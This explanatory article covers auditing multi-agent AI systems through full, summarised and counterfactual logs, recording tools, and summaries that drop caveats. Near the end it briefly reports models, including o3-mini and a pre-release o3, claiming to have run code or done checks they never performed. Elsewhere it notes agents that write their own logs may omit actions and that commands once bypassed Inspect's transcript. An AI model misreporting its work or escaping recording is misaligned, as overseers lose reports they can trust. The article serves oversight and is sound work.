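# Auditing multi-agent AI systems with full, summarised and counterfactual agent logs

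## What a multi-agent log contains and what an audit asks of it

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several agents work on one task. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the results and chooses its next step until it stops. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a June 2025 definition from the AI company Anthropic, which describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". When one agent divides a task among others, the user doesn't see most of the work, and often the agent writing the final answer hasn't read it either. The logs of the run are then the main evidence of how the answer came about.

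Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define auditing as the reconstruction of a system's behaviour from trustworthy evidence. In their example, a company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later the recipient complains that the email contained confidential information. The company has to establish what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. According to Nian and colleagues, most deployed systems record too little to answer these questions with confidence, often omitting retries, approvals and hand-offs of work or findings from one agent to another. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) argues that auditors need to trace single actions to their basis even when the run as a whole succeeds.

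### One task, several contexts

In an invented example, a user asks a multi-agent system how much a company's revenue grew in 2025. A lead agent divides the task among three sub-agents (Search, Calculation and Review) and assembles the answer. The Search agent looks up the figures and reports revenue of 40 million for 2024 and 50 million for 2025, noting that the second figure is a forecast. The lead agent passes the Calculation agent a summary of this reply that omits the note. The Calculation agent works out (50 − 40) / 40 and reports growth of 25%. The Review agent checks only the arithmetic, which is correct, and the user reads that revenue grew by 25%. Actual 2025 revenue, which no agent looked up, was 44 million, so growth was 10%.

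The error depends on how such systems pass text between agents. Each agent works from its own *context*, the text its model can read when producing the next step. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes a common arrangement. A sub-agent normally starts without the lead agent's conversation or tool results. It receives its standing instructions, its tool definitions, usually a file of project rules, and one prompt written by the lead agent. Its searches and tool results stay in its own context, and only its final message returns to the lead agent. The lead agent may shorten that message in its own response unless the developer instructs it to keep the text verbatim. Sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, by default up to three layers deep. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that only the top-level sub-agent's summary then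 reaches the main conversation.

*RobotUse* (2026), a paper on language models that direct robots, expresses the same arrangement as an equation:

$$H_{i+1} = H_i \oplus \left(g_i, \rho(h^{(i)})\right)$$

$H_i$ is the lead agent's history before hand-off $i$, $g_i$ is the subgoal it assigns, $h^{(i)}$ is the sub-agent's full history, $\rho(h^{(i)})$ is the report on that work, and $\oplus$ means "append". The sub-agent's history enters the lead agent's history only through this report. In the revenue case, the Search agent's report included the forecast note, but the lead agent left it out of the subgoal it wrote for the Calculation agent at the next hand-off.

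Other systems connect their agents differently, and an auditor has to know the connections before reading the log. In the centralised design that *Agents that Matter* (2026) describes, the lead agent has no tools for acting on the environment. It writes a plan with one subtask for each worker, reads all their findings, decides after each round whether there is enough evidence, and writes the answer. The workers cannot communicate directly. A hybrid design also gives each worker its peers' findings between rounds. The Review agent in the revenue system never received the forecast note. In a hybrid design it would have, and an auditor could fairly have faulted it for overlooking the note.

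Sub-agents can do better with a selection of the context than with all of it. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared three policies on 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants: sub-agents received only the instruction, the lead agent's entire context, or a selection made by the lead agent. The selection scored highest. The instruction alone left out details from earlier steps that the sub-agents needed, while the entire context often included irrelevant material. But the lead agent can also leave necessary details out of its selection. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the lead agent delegates coding to a sub-agent that receives only what the lead agent writes into each call and any files that remain in the shared workspace. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the lead agent had a required detail and never passed it on. That rate is a lower bound, because a detail that arrived after the sub-agent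 had written the code was counted as the sub-agent's error. On compliance-review tasks, builds with such an omission averaged a score of 0.18, against 0.44 for the rest, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Four kinds of log

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task, the system prompt, the tools and the conditions for stopping. Execution covers the model's text at each step, often with its reasoning, and the tool calls, results and error messages that follow. The outputs are the final submission and, if someone grades it, the grader's instructions and decision. Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent was given, because its instructions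 come from the test, the surrounding software and the model's provider.

A *trajectory* is the ordered record of one run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) writes it as $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$, where $s_t$ is the system's state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action that follows, and $\phi(t)$ is the agent that acts. The notation assumes that exactly one agent acts at a time.

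*QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba on training agents for long tasks, analyses a run in which an agent used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, to build a Python library from a written specification. The run took 636 model requests and left ten separate message histories, three from the main agent and seven from five sub-agent invocations. Two of the ten were summaries, which the software requests so that an agent can continue from a shorter text. The main agent once tried to start four sub-agents at the same time, but the software allowed only two. One task was interrupted and needed a second attempt. Between the two attempts, a test run reported success on 259 tests even though several of the required packages were missing. Joining the ten histories end to end would give some replies a context that the model did not have when it wrote them. It is therefore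 better to treat the trajectory of a multi-agent run as a set of histories, together with the links that show which agent started which.

A *verbatim trajectory* keeps the prompts, reasoning where available, messages, tool calls and tool results word for word. A *full-response log* keeps each sub-agent's complete reply to the lead agent but may omit the steps that produced it.

A *summarised log* is a shortened account of a sub-agent's work, written by a model or a person. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) gives a careful example from software engineering. A model condenses each trajectory into four fields: the goal of the task, the context the agent explored, the edits it made and an overview of its path. The model's instructions are to describe observable actions and not to guess at correctness or at reasoning it cannot observe. However, the model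 also receives the benchmark's reference solution, to help it align files and changes across agents. This matters if the summaries are reused for an audit, because access to the right answer may change which steps the model mentions.

A *counterfactual trajectory* is the record of a re-run in which someone changed one chosen part. For example, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) keeps a search agent's logged steps up to a certain search, deletes one of the ten documents returned, and lets the agent continue. Since a language model can take a different path on every run, a difference after the change may be due to chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) guards against this by restarting the run from the same step five times with the original action, as a placebo, and five times with the replacement action, then comparing the success rates.

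The table shows the middle steps of the revenue case in each form.

| Step | Verbatim trajectory | Full-response log | Summarised log | Counterfactual trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The assignment, the query, the text of every result, the reply | "Revenue was 40 million in 2024 and 50 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is a forecast." | Search agent found revenue of 40 million (2024) and 50 million (2025). | Same as the original |
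| Hand-off to the Calculation agent | "2024: 40 million. 2025: 50 million. Compute the growth rate." | Absent | Absent | Changed: "2025: 50 million (forecast)" |
| Calculation | The division, its result, the reply | "Revenue grew by 25%." | Calculation agent found growth of 25%. | New text, for example "Projected growth is 25%." |
| Review | The assignment, the repeated division, the reply | "The calculation is correct." | Review agent confirmed the result. | New text |

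An auditor with the full-response log can tell that the forecast note was present after the search and missing by the calculation, but not whether the lead agent failed to pass it on or the Calculation agent received it and ignored it. Only the text of the hand-off would show which happened. The summarised log omits the note, and its last entry reads as if the answer had been checked, when only one division was.

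### Four questions for an auditor

An auditor needs the verbatim trajectory to establish *what happened*. Nian and colleagues distinguish actions that a log covers from actions that an auditor can recover. An entry that notes a database call but omits the query and the returned data covers the call, but the auditor can't reconstruct the call from it. Missing details also limit which rules an auditor can check. Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts on a rule: compliance, violation, and undecidable. The verdict is undecidable if the relevant entries all lack a field that the rule depends on, however many events the log holds. For example, if the operator of the revenue system forbade its agents to present forecasts as results, the verbatim trajectory would show a clear violation, but the verdict from the summarised log would be undecidable because that log doesn't mark any figure as a forecast.

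A complete record of the run may not show whether the answer was right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. None of the logs in the table contains the figure of 44 million, so the auditor has to get it from the company's accounts.

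To identify which part of a multi-agent system caused an outcome, an auditor needs to know what would have happened if that part had behaved differently. As the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts it, a log can prove that a sub-agent sent a message, but "never that the outcome would have differed without it". Auditors can use verbatim trajectories to find candidate causes and then test them with counterfactual trajectories. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), for example, has the model generate a chosen step again and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts.

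Zhang and colleagues define this formally. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The mistake is decisive if $Z(\tau) = 1$ and $Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$. Where several mistakes qualify, the earliest is *the decisive error*. The definition is precise only once someone has specified what counts as success. If only "10%" counts in the revenue run, restoring the forecast note may not make the run succeed, since no agent has the actual figure. The search that stopped at a forecast is then the main suspect. If a clearly labelled forecast is good enough, the lead agent's summary is the natural candidate.

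An auditor who asks why an agent acted as it did may want to know which earlier text the action was based on. The answer can depend on which part of the action the auditor asks about. For a single action, *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* traces the choice of tool to a policy and the reservation number in the call to a different text. An auditor would look for both texts in a verbatim trajectory. In the revenue case, the trajectory would show whether the lead agent had asked the Review agent to check the sources or only the sum.

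The auditor may instead want to know what produced the action inside the model. The closest thing to this in a log is the *reasoning trace*, the text a model produces while working towards a reply or an action. The survey by Wang and colleagues classes it as a self-report, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note it never mentions. A trace's *faithfulness* is the degree to which it reflects what produced the action, and an auditor cannot measure it by reading alone, however carefully.

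Estimating how often such runs occur takes many logs because agents vary from one attempt to the next. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues explain that the evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, and the main risk is missing one. A claim about what raises or lowers the success rate needs labels that people have checked for both false positives and false negatives, and a causal claim needs an experiment. In their analysis of a simulated airline help desk, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on consistent task success, but by counting cases in the logs, they found that users talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often.

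Summarised logs are most useful at this scale. A guide from OpenAI describes turning each of many runs into a compact document, looking for patterns across the collection, and then examining one pattern in detail to find where a person should look next. The summaries have to preserve whatever the auditor wants to count. Someone who searched only summarised logs for forecasts that agents had presented as results would miss the revenue run, because its summary doesn't mention a forecast.

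## Recording a run so that it can be read and repeated

An operator has to save most of an auditor's evidence while the agents are still working. Web pages change, temporary files disappear, and some model providers send a summary of a model's reasoning only if the original request asks for one.

### The recording procedure

Each run needs an identifier, and so does each agent invocation. The record of an invocation should also include the identifier of the agent that started it. If an interrupted sub-agent makes a second attempt, that attempt needs its own identifier, or the auditor may read the two as one. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans* describes a tag in the Drupal web-publishing software that carries the same thread identifier for calls by a parent agent and a sub-agent. An auditor could use that tag to group the calls but not to tell the agents apart. Honeycomb,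 which makes monitoring software, advises developers to give every sub-agent a distinct name for this reason.

For every model call, the recording software then saves the exact context: the standing instructions, the tool definitions and the messages, in the order the model received them. This takes a lot of space, because each call normally sends the whole conversation again. If every call adds $m$ tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), then $N$ calls send

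$$m(1 + 2 + \cdots + N) = \frac{mN(N+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. For 100 calls that each add 1,000 tokens, that is about 5 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. The software can store each message once and refer back to it without losing anything. UK AISI's *Log Files*, the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software Inspect, reports that this method and better compression together made typical agent logs about ten times smaller.

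The third step is to save the model's outputs, its tool calls, their results, and all errors and retries. Each result should carry the identifier of the call that produced it. The log should also record why the model stopped, since a reply cut off by a length limit can look finished. Retries matter because a failed request may still have had an effect. If an email tool sends a message and then times out, a retry sends the message again, but a log of successful calls shows only one.

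The record also needs the model's version and settings. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records that running software emits, has separate fields for the model a developer requested and the model that answered. In an example from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, these are "gpt-4" and the more specific "gpt-4-0613". Settings include the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI allows developers to change the effort partway through a conversation on some models, but later responses still show the original setting. A recorder that copies the effort from the response will therefore log the wrong value after a change, so it has to save the update as well.

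Finally, the recorder saves checkpoints for resuming the run. A checkpoint needs the agents' histories and the state of the environment: files, database contents, installed packages, and any sub-agents still running. Good times to save one are before each hand-off and before any action that cannot be undone. The agents' saved states must be consistent with each other. If a checkpoint captures the lead agent just before it sends an assignment and the Calculation agent just after receiving it, the lead agent will send the assignment again when the run resumes, and the Calculation agent will have it twice. Operators cannot restore an outside website to an earlier state, so the resumed run has to use the saved tool results instead.

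In the revenue run, the entry for the Calculation agent's first model call might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run | revenue-017 |
| Agent; started by | calculation-1; lead-1 |
| Event; follows | 12; 11 (the hand-off) |
| Start; end | 10:42:07.120; 10:42:09.480 UTC |
| Context | Instructions, version 3; tool definitions, version 2; "2024: 40 million. 2025: 50 million. Compute the growth rate." |
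| Model requested; model that answered | example-model; example-model-2026-10-01 |
| Settings | Medium effort; at most 4,000 output tokens |
| Reasoning | Summary and encrypted copy, both saved |
| Output | Call c-1 to the calculator: (50 − 40) / 40 |
| Reason for stopping | Tool call |
| Tool result | c-1: 0.25 |
| Attempts | Request r-81 timed out; request r-82 succeeded |
| Last checkpoint | cp-6 |

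The instructions and tool definitions appear as version numbers because the recorder has already stored their full text.

### OpenTelemetry and Inspect

The basic unit in OpenTelemetry is the *span*, a record of one operation with its start, its end and a link to the operation that contains it. The conventions for generative AI define spans for invoking an agent, calling a model and executing a tool. By default, these spans contain almost none of the text that agents read and write. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells makers of recording software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because such text is often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. An auditor of the revenue run might learn from the default log which agents ran, for how long, on which models and with how many tokens, but would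 not find the forecast note.

For systems in live use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting a reference to it in the span. The operator can then restrict who reads the text without restricting access to the rest of the log. TinyFish points out that OpenTelemetry's conventions have standard fields for a tool call's arguments and result, but not for whether a policy permitted the call or a person approved it. Operators who need to show this have to add their own fields, even if they record all the text.

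The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked as in development, and had not officially released them there by August 21. Two logs may therefore use different names for the same field, so each log should include the version of the conventions it follows.

Inspect is designed for tests, where a log's contents matter more than storage costs or customers' privacy. Its logs hold each test item's input, messages, events, output and score. Each span has its own identifier and its parent's, so an auditor can rebuild the tree of agents. But by default Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. To preserve every request exactly, an operator has to switch on full logging of model calls. For OpenAI,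 Anthropic and several other providers, Inspect also saves the provider's identifier for every request, including retries, except in batch mode.

OpenTelemetry is the more natural choice for a system that already serves customers, and Inspect for a test before release. Inspect makes a run easier to repeat, because it can export the task, models and settings from a log as a file and start a new run from that file. Auditors should be careful with logs from strangers, because retrying or rescoring an Inspect log runs code that the log names, although reading it doesn't.

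### What providers return of a model's reasoning

Auditors can rarely obtain a model's raw reasoning. Anthropic, in *Thinking*, and OpenAI both rule out access to it for the models they offer through their programming interfaces (APIs). Google's *Gemini가 생각 중*, the Korean edition of its guide to reasoning in Gemini 3 and 2.5, lists only an encrypted signature and an optional summary for each reasoning step.

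| Models | Raw reasoning | Readable summary | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Never returned | On request for newer models, by default for some older ones | In every reasoning block |
| GPT, through the API (OpenAI) | Never returned | On request | By default when OpenAI does not store the response |
| Gemini 3 and 2.5 (Google) | No field for it | Optional and sometimes empty | In every reasoning step |

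Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an exception. A user on OpenAI's developer forum notes that the company's open-weight model gpt-oss gives full access to its reasoning (*Purpose of response.reasoning_text*).

Operators therefore have to turn summaries on before the run. Anthropic uses a different model to write them, so this part of the log is summarised even if everything else is verbatim. Some Claude models also write short progress notes for the user between tool calls. When summaries are on, these notes arrive in the same form as the reasoning, so an auditor could easily mistake one for the other. Operators can't rely on getting the full reasoning by asking the model to write it in its reply, because several Claude models may refuse. Even with the full text, an auditor would not know whether the reasoning was faithful.

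A summary may be missing even though the model reasoned. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user shows a 2026 response from GPT-5.2 with an empty summary, although the request asked for one. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens each response used. If the count is above zero and the summary is empty, the log is missing reasoning that took place.

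The auditor can't read the encrypted reasoning, but the model may need it to continue the run as before. Both companies have restricted its reuse, partly to prevent distillation, which means training another model on these outputs. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the text before a reasoning block has changed since the block was produced. If it has, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this, drops the block. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since August 31, 2026 on several other models. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes reasoning that follows an edited passage and gives the cause in a response field that the recorder should save.

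Suppose an auditor changes a tool result at step 5 of a run. If the agent then generates every later step afresh, it keeps its reasoning from steps 1 to 4. But if the auditor keeps the logged steps 6 to 10, the agent loses the reasoning attached to them, so the re-run differs from the original in both the tool result and the missing reasoning. An outside auditor can lose more of the reasoning, because on four recent Claude models, only the account that created a reasoning block, or an account linked to it, can use the block. With any other account, the API drops the reasoning and continues without an error. It is therefore safest to do the re-run in the operator's own account.

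### Gaps in a log and how to find them

To interpret a *truncated tool result*, an auditor needs to know whether the software cut it before or after the model read it. If a web page was shortened before it reached the Search agent's model, the agent may never have seen a forecast note near the end, but if only the stored copy was shortened, the agent could have read the note even though it is missing from the log. The recorder can show which happened by saving the length and a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes) of both the result the tool returned and the text sent to the model. Without these records, the auditor can count the tokens in the logged context and compare the total with the input token count the provider reported for the call. A much lower total in the log suggests missing text, but on many Claude models earlier reasoning that no one can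 read also counts towards the input, so it can cause a shortfall too.

*Compaction*, the replacement of older messages with a summary, can remove details before a hand-off. If the lead agent's software had compacted its context after the search, the forecast note might have disappeared before the lead agent wrote the assignment. The auditor would then trace the error to the compaction rather than the hand-off. The log should therefore record each compaction as an event, with the text before and after it. An auditor can look for unlogged compactions by tracking the input-token count across an agent's calls. The count normally rises, and a sudden fall means that something has removed text. The cause isn't always compaction, because some older Claude models drop previous reasoning when a new user message arrives.

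When agents work in parallel, a log may list events in the order they were written to disk, not the order they happened. Timestamps help if the agents share a clock, and UK AISI has added a view to Inspect that shows all the terminals in a test item on one clock. But clocks on different machines can disagree by more than the time between two steps. Links between events are more reliable. Event $a$ certainly came before event $b$ if the same agent did $a$ first, if $b$ is the receipt of a message sent in $a$, or if a chain of such steps leads from $a$ to $b$. If no chain connects two events, their order is unknown without a common clock. For shared files, the recorder can number the versions and note which version each agent read. An auditor can then check that every message has a sender, that no agent read a version before it existed, and that no agent's event numbers have gaps.

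The most serious gap arises when the agent under audit writes the log. It can leave out an action, by mistake or otherwise, and the remaining entries may still be consistent with each other. UK AISI warns more generally that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it. The recorder should run outside the agents, where they have no permission to write. A common choice is a gateway, a server that model requests pass through, but Wang points out that a gateway misses local tool use and any calls that go around it. External recording software can also miss actions. UK AISI recently fixed a fault in Inspect that had let agents' commands bypass the transcript.

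An auditor should therefore compare the logged actions with evidence from outside the log. Let $L$ be the set of files that an agent changed according to the log, and $D$ the set that differ between two checkpoints. Any file in $D$ but not in $L$ changed without a logged action. If a file is in $L$ but not in $D$, the write failed, was later reversed, or never took place. This comparison misses files that an agent only read, or that it created and deleted between the checkpoints. For those, and for emails, payments and database queries, the auditor needs the records of the server that handled the action. In the revenue run, the search provider's records could confirm that the Search agent sent the logged query and no others. The model provider's request identifiers serve the same purpose for model calls.

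To detect later tampering, the recorder can chain the entries together. For each entry $e_i$ it computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. Changing or deleting an entry changes every hash after it. If someone outside the operator's control holds the last hash, the operator can't rewrite the log unnoticed. The chain offers no protection against an entry that was false when the recorder first received it.

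### Replaying a run and running it again

A complete record doesn't guarantee that the same settings will produce the same run. A language model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, and the software usually draws one at random with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*. With two candidates scored 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at $T = 1$ and a chance above 99.99% at $T = 0.1$. A low temperature therefore makes repetition more likely, but operators can't always choose it. On recent Claude models, Anthropic rejects any temperature other than the default. Some providers accept a *seed*, a number that fixes the random draws, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

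A repeated run can differ slightly from the original even if the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers may add in a different order depending on which other requests they are processing, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can change which one scores higher. After one different token, the model continues from different text. The provider may also have updated the model without changing its name, a search may return new pages, or parallel sub-agents may finish in a different order. The chance of a mismatch grows with the length of the run. If each of 100 steps had an independent 99% chance of matching the original, the whole run would match only about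 37% of the time.

An auditor can avoid the randomness by *replaying* the run, which means feeding the stored model outputs and tool results back through the surrounding software without calling any model. If the record is complete and the software has no randomness of its own, the replay should pass through the same states and reach the same answer. A mismatch points to a missing entry or a change in the software, so replay is a good way to check that the record is complete. Replay also takes little compute, and it repeats no outside actions as long as the tools stay switched off.

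Replay doesn't show what the agents would do on another attempt. To find that out, the auditor has to run the models again, preferably many times. The tools take real actions in these new runs, so an agent that sent an email in the original run may send another unless the auditor gives it a test mailbox.

A counterfactual trajectory combines replay with new model runs. The auditor replays the stored steps up to a checkpoint, which holds them constant and avoids generating them again. The auditor then makes a change and has to run the models from that point, because the stored replies were responses to messages that the agents no longer receive.

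## Full logs compared with summaries

During a run, agents write summaries to hand work to each other or to replace a context that has grown too long. These summaries can cause a failure, because the next agent acts on them. After the run, a model or a person may write a summary so that an auditor has less to read. That summary cannot affect the run, but it can hide a failure or make the wrong agent look responsible.

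The revenue run contains an example of each. The lead agent's message to the Calculation agent left out the forecast note, which led to the false answer. The audit entry for the Search agent left out the same note. That omission didn't affect the answer, but it keeps the auditor from seeing what went wrong. The lead agent's message is itself evidence, so the log should preserve it word for word even if the operator condenses everything else.

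A summary that works well for agents may still be a poor one for auditors. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with compaction, prints the instruction its agents receive. Each agent must write a hand-off for another agent that will resume the task, covering progress and key decisions, important constraints and observations, the remaining steps, and any data or references needed to continue. The new context then holds the original task, this summary, and the latest action with its result. The software removes everything else, including the previous summary. The instruction is sensible for finishing a task, but it requires failed attempts and sources to be recorded only as far as the next agent needs them.

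In slhck.info's *Agent handoffs and human bottleneck* (2026), a developer who supervises coding agents describes giving up on automatic compaction for long sessions because it was hard to see what had been kept and what had been lost. The developer now usually has the agent write an explicit hand-off document and reads it before the next session starts. The document also gives an auditor a record of what the next agent received.

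### What summaries leave out

The most detailed measurements concern caveats. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent hands work to another, in fields such as scheduling, human resources and legal compliance. Each transcript contained facts that the next agent needed and caveats that qualified or restricted them. Some caveats were hedges, such as "not confirmed", and others limited who could see a fact. Several models wrote hand-offs, and an LLM judge scored how well each caveat and each fact survived, from 0 (absent) to 1 (preserved). The judge's labels matched human labels on 92% of a sample of 100.

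| Model | Caveats, standard hand-offs | Caveats, 40-word limit | Caveats, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

In the 25-word summaries, between 25% and 39% of the caveats disappeared entirely, but none of the facts did. The caveat scores combine hedges with privacy restrictions, so the score for hedges alone may be higher or lower. The scenarios were also invented. On 493 transcripts written by another team, the score for caveats under compression was even lower, at 0.28.

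When a summary drops a caveat, it often produces an *overgeneralisation*, a claim broader than its evidence. "The tests passed on Linux" becomes "the tests passed", and "forecast revenue of 50 million" becomes "revenue of 50 million". Every word in the summary may come from the original, so a reader who checks it word by word could approve it.

Presenting a caveat as an instruction had little effect on whether models kept it. When Wang, Goyal and colleagues relabelled the same caveats from "context" to "instructions", the scores moved by no more than about 0.07 in either direction. A separate field was more effective. When each fact came with a correct list of the people allowed to see it, the two main models disclosed nothing improper in 48 answers each. When the researchers reversed the lists, the models disclosed protected facts in 44 and 38 of the 48. The operator of the revenue system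 could likewise add a field that marks every figure as reported, estimated or forecast, but the field is useful only if someone checks that the entries are right.

Summaries also lose sources. Teaching slides from UT Austin list source links, qualifiers and open questions as the first things to disappear when agents summarise summaries, though the slides offer no data. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that people testing an early version noticed its agents consistently chose content farms, websites built to rank highly in searches, over academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic then added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions. An auditor couldn't find this pattern in summaries that give only the findings, since "revenue of 50 million" reads the same whether it came from an annual report or a content farm.

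Summaries often omit *failed attempts* by design. Rahul Garg, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that they should stay in a sub-agent's context and never reach the lead agent. This may well help the lead agent, but an auditor may need to see them. Suppose the Search agent used a forecast because it had tried and failed to download the company's annual report. An operator who saw the failed download would know to repair the download tool. Failed attempts also affect how strongly a success counts as evidence. If a faulty program passes an unreliable test 20% of the time, it has a $1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$ chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so "the test passed" would be true but very weak evidence that the program works.

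Disagreement between agents is a warning sign that an auditor can easily follow up, provided the log records it. If the lead agent had used two Search agents, one might have found 50 million and the other 44 million. A summary that reported only the figure the lead agent chose would hide the disagreement. The summary should give both figures and any reason the lead agent gave for its choice.

Finally, a summary can report work as completed when an agent only claimed to have done it. Halstead and Westover describe asking o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for the result of some code and telling it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that difficult requests like this frequently reveal intentional deception in a model's reasoning, where the model claims to have done something it hasn't. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, reported in 2025 that a pre-release version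 of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code although it had no tool for doing so. Both models are now old, so these reports are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is today.

Suppose the Review agent replied, "I checked the figures against the annual report." A summariser could easily shorten this to "Review agent checked the figures against the annual report," which presents the agent's claim as fact. The full-response log would preserve the original wording, but an auditor would need the tool calls in the verbatim trajectory to see whether the agent opened the report. If the recorder captured every call and none opened the report, the claim is false. An operator can reduce this problem by telling the summariser to write "reported checking" unless it can cite the tool call that performed the check.

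### How a summary can blame the wrong agent

In the revenue run, the Search agent labelled its revenue figure of 50 million as a forecast, and the lead agent removed the label. In the summarised log, the Search agent finds revenue of 50 million and the later arithmetic is correct. If an auditor has only this log and learns from the company's accounts that 2025 revenue was 44 million, they will probably blame the Search agent. An operator who trusts the summary might then buy a better search tool or tell the Search agent to be more accurate, but the lead agent would still drop caveats.

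Stopping at a forecast may still count against the Search agent, but that is a different fault and needs a different repair.

The summarised log has one entry for each sub-agent and none for the hand-offs between them, so the auditor is likely to blame a hand-off mistake on one of the two agents involved.

*AppSci-Bench* traces failures to one of three causes. In a hand-off loss, the lead agent had the name of a required field but did not include it in any call to a sub-agent. In an elicitation gap, the lead agent never obtained the information. In an implementation error, the sub-agent received the information but still made the mistake. To tell these apart, an auditor has to compare the lead agent's context with the exact text of each assignment. A summary such as "the coding agent produced a file without the required field" fits all three causes but mentions only the coding agent.

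### How much agents should tell each other

Developers of multi-agent systems have been arguing since June 2025 about how much agents should share. That month Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Context Engineering* (2025), a commentary on the post, gives its two principles. The first is that agents should share full traces of their work, not just individual messages. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. For example, one coding agent might store dates with the day first while another expects the month first. Each choice is reasonable, but the combined program will misread some dates.

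According to *Cognition / Devin*, the argument is that a sub-agent given only a summary or a single message doesn't know which decisions other agents have already made, and may misread its task. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares splitting a task between agents to a game of telephone. Yan's post recommended one agent that works through a task in order. For tasks too long for that, it proposed a separate model to compress the history, so even Cognition accepted that agents sometimes need summaries.

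Anthropic's post on its research system, published a day later, argued for delegation. The system's sub-agents search in parallel and condense what they find. On Anthropic's internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. The multi-agent system also correctly identified all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a task that the single agent searched slowly and failed to complete.

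The multi-agent system may have done better largely because it used more tokens, so it isn't clear how much of this gain came from condensing the findings. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while agents in general used about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance.

Anthropic also describes hand-offs that went wrong early on, when the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now wants every assignment to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. It also recommends that sub-agents save results such as code or reports in full to a file and pass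 the lead agent a reference to it. This keeps the lead agent's context short and means nobody has to rely on a paraphrase.

The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggested. Anthropic advised against multi-agent systems for tasks in which all agents need the same context, and considered most coding tasks less suitable than research. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* explains the difference by noting that reading is easier to parallelise than writing. Agents editing the same program often interfere with each other, which rarely happens when they read different web pages.

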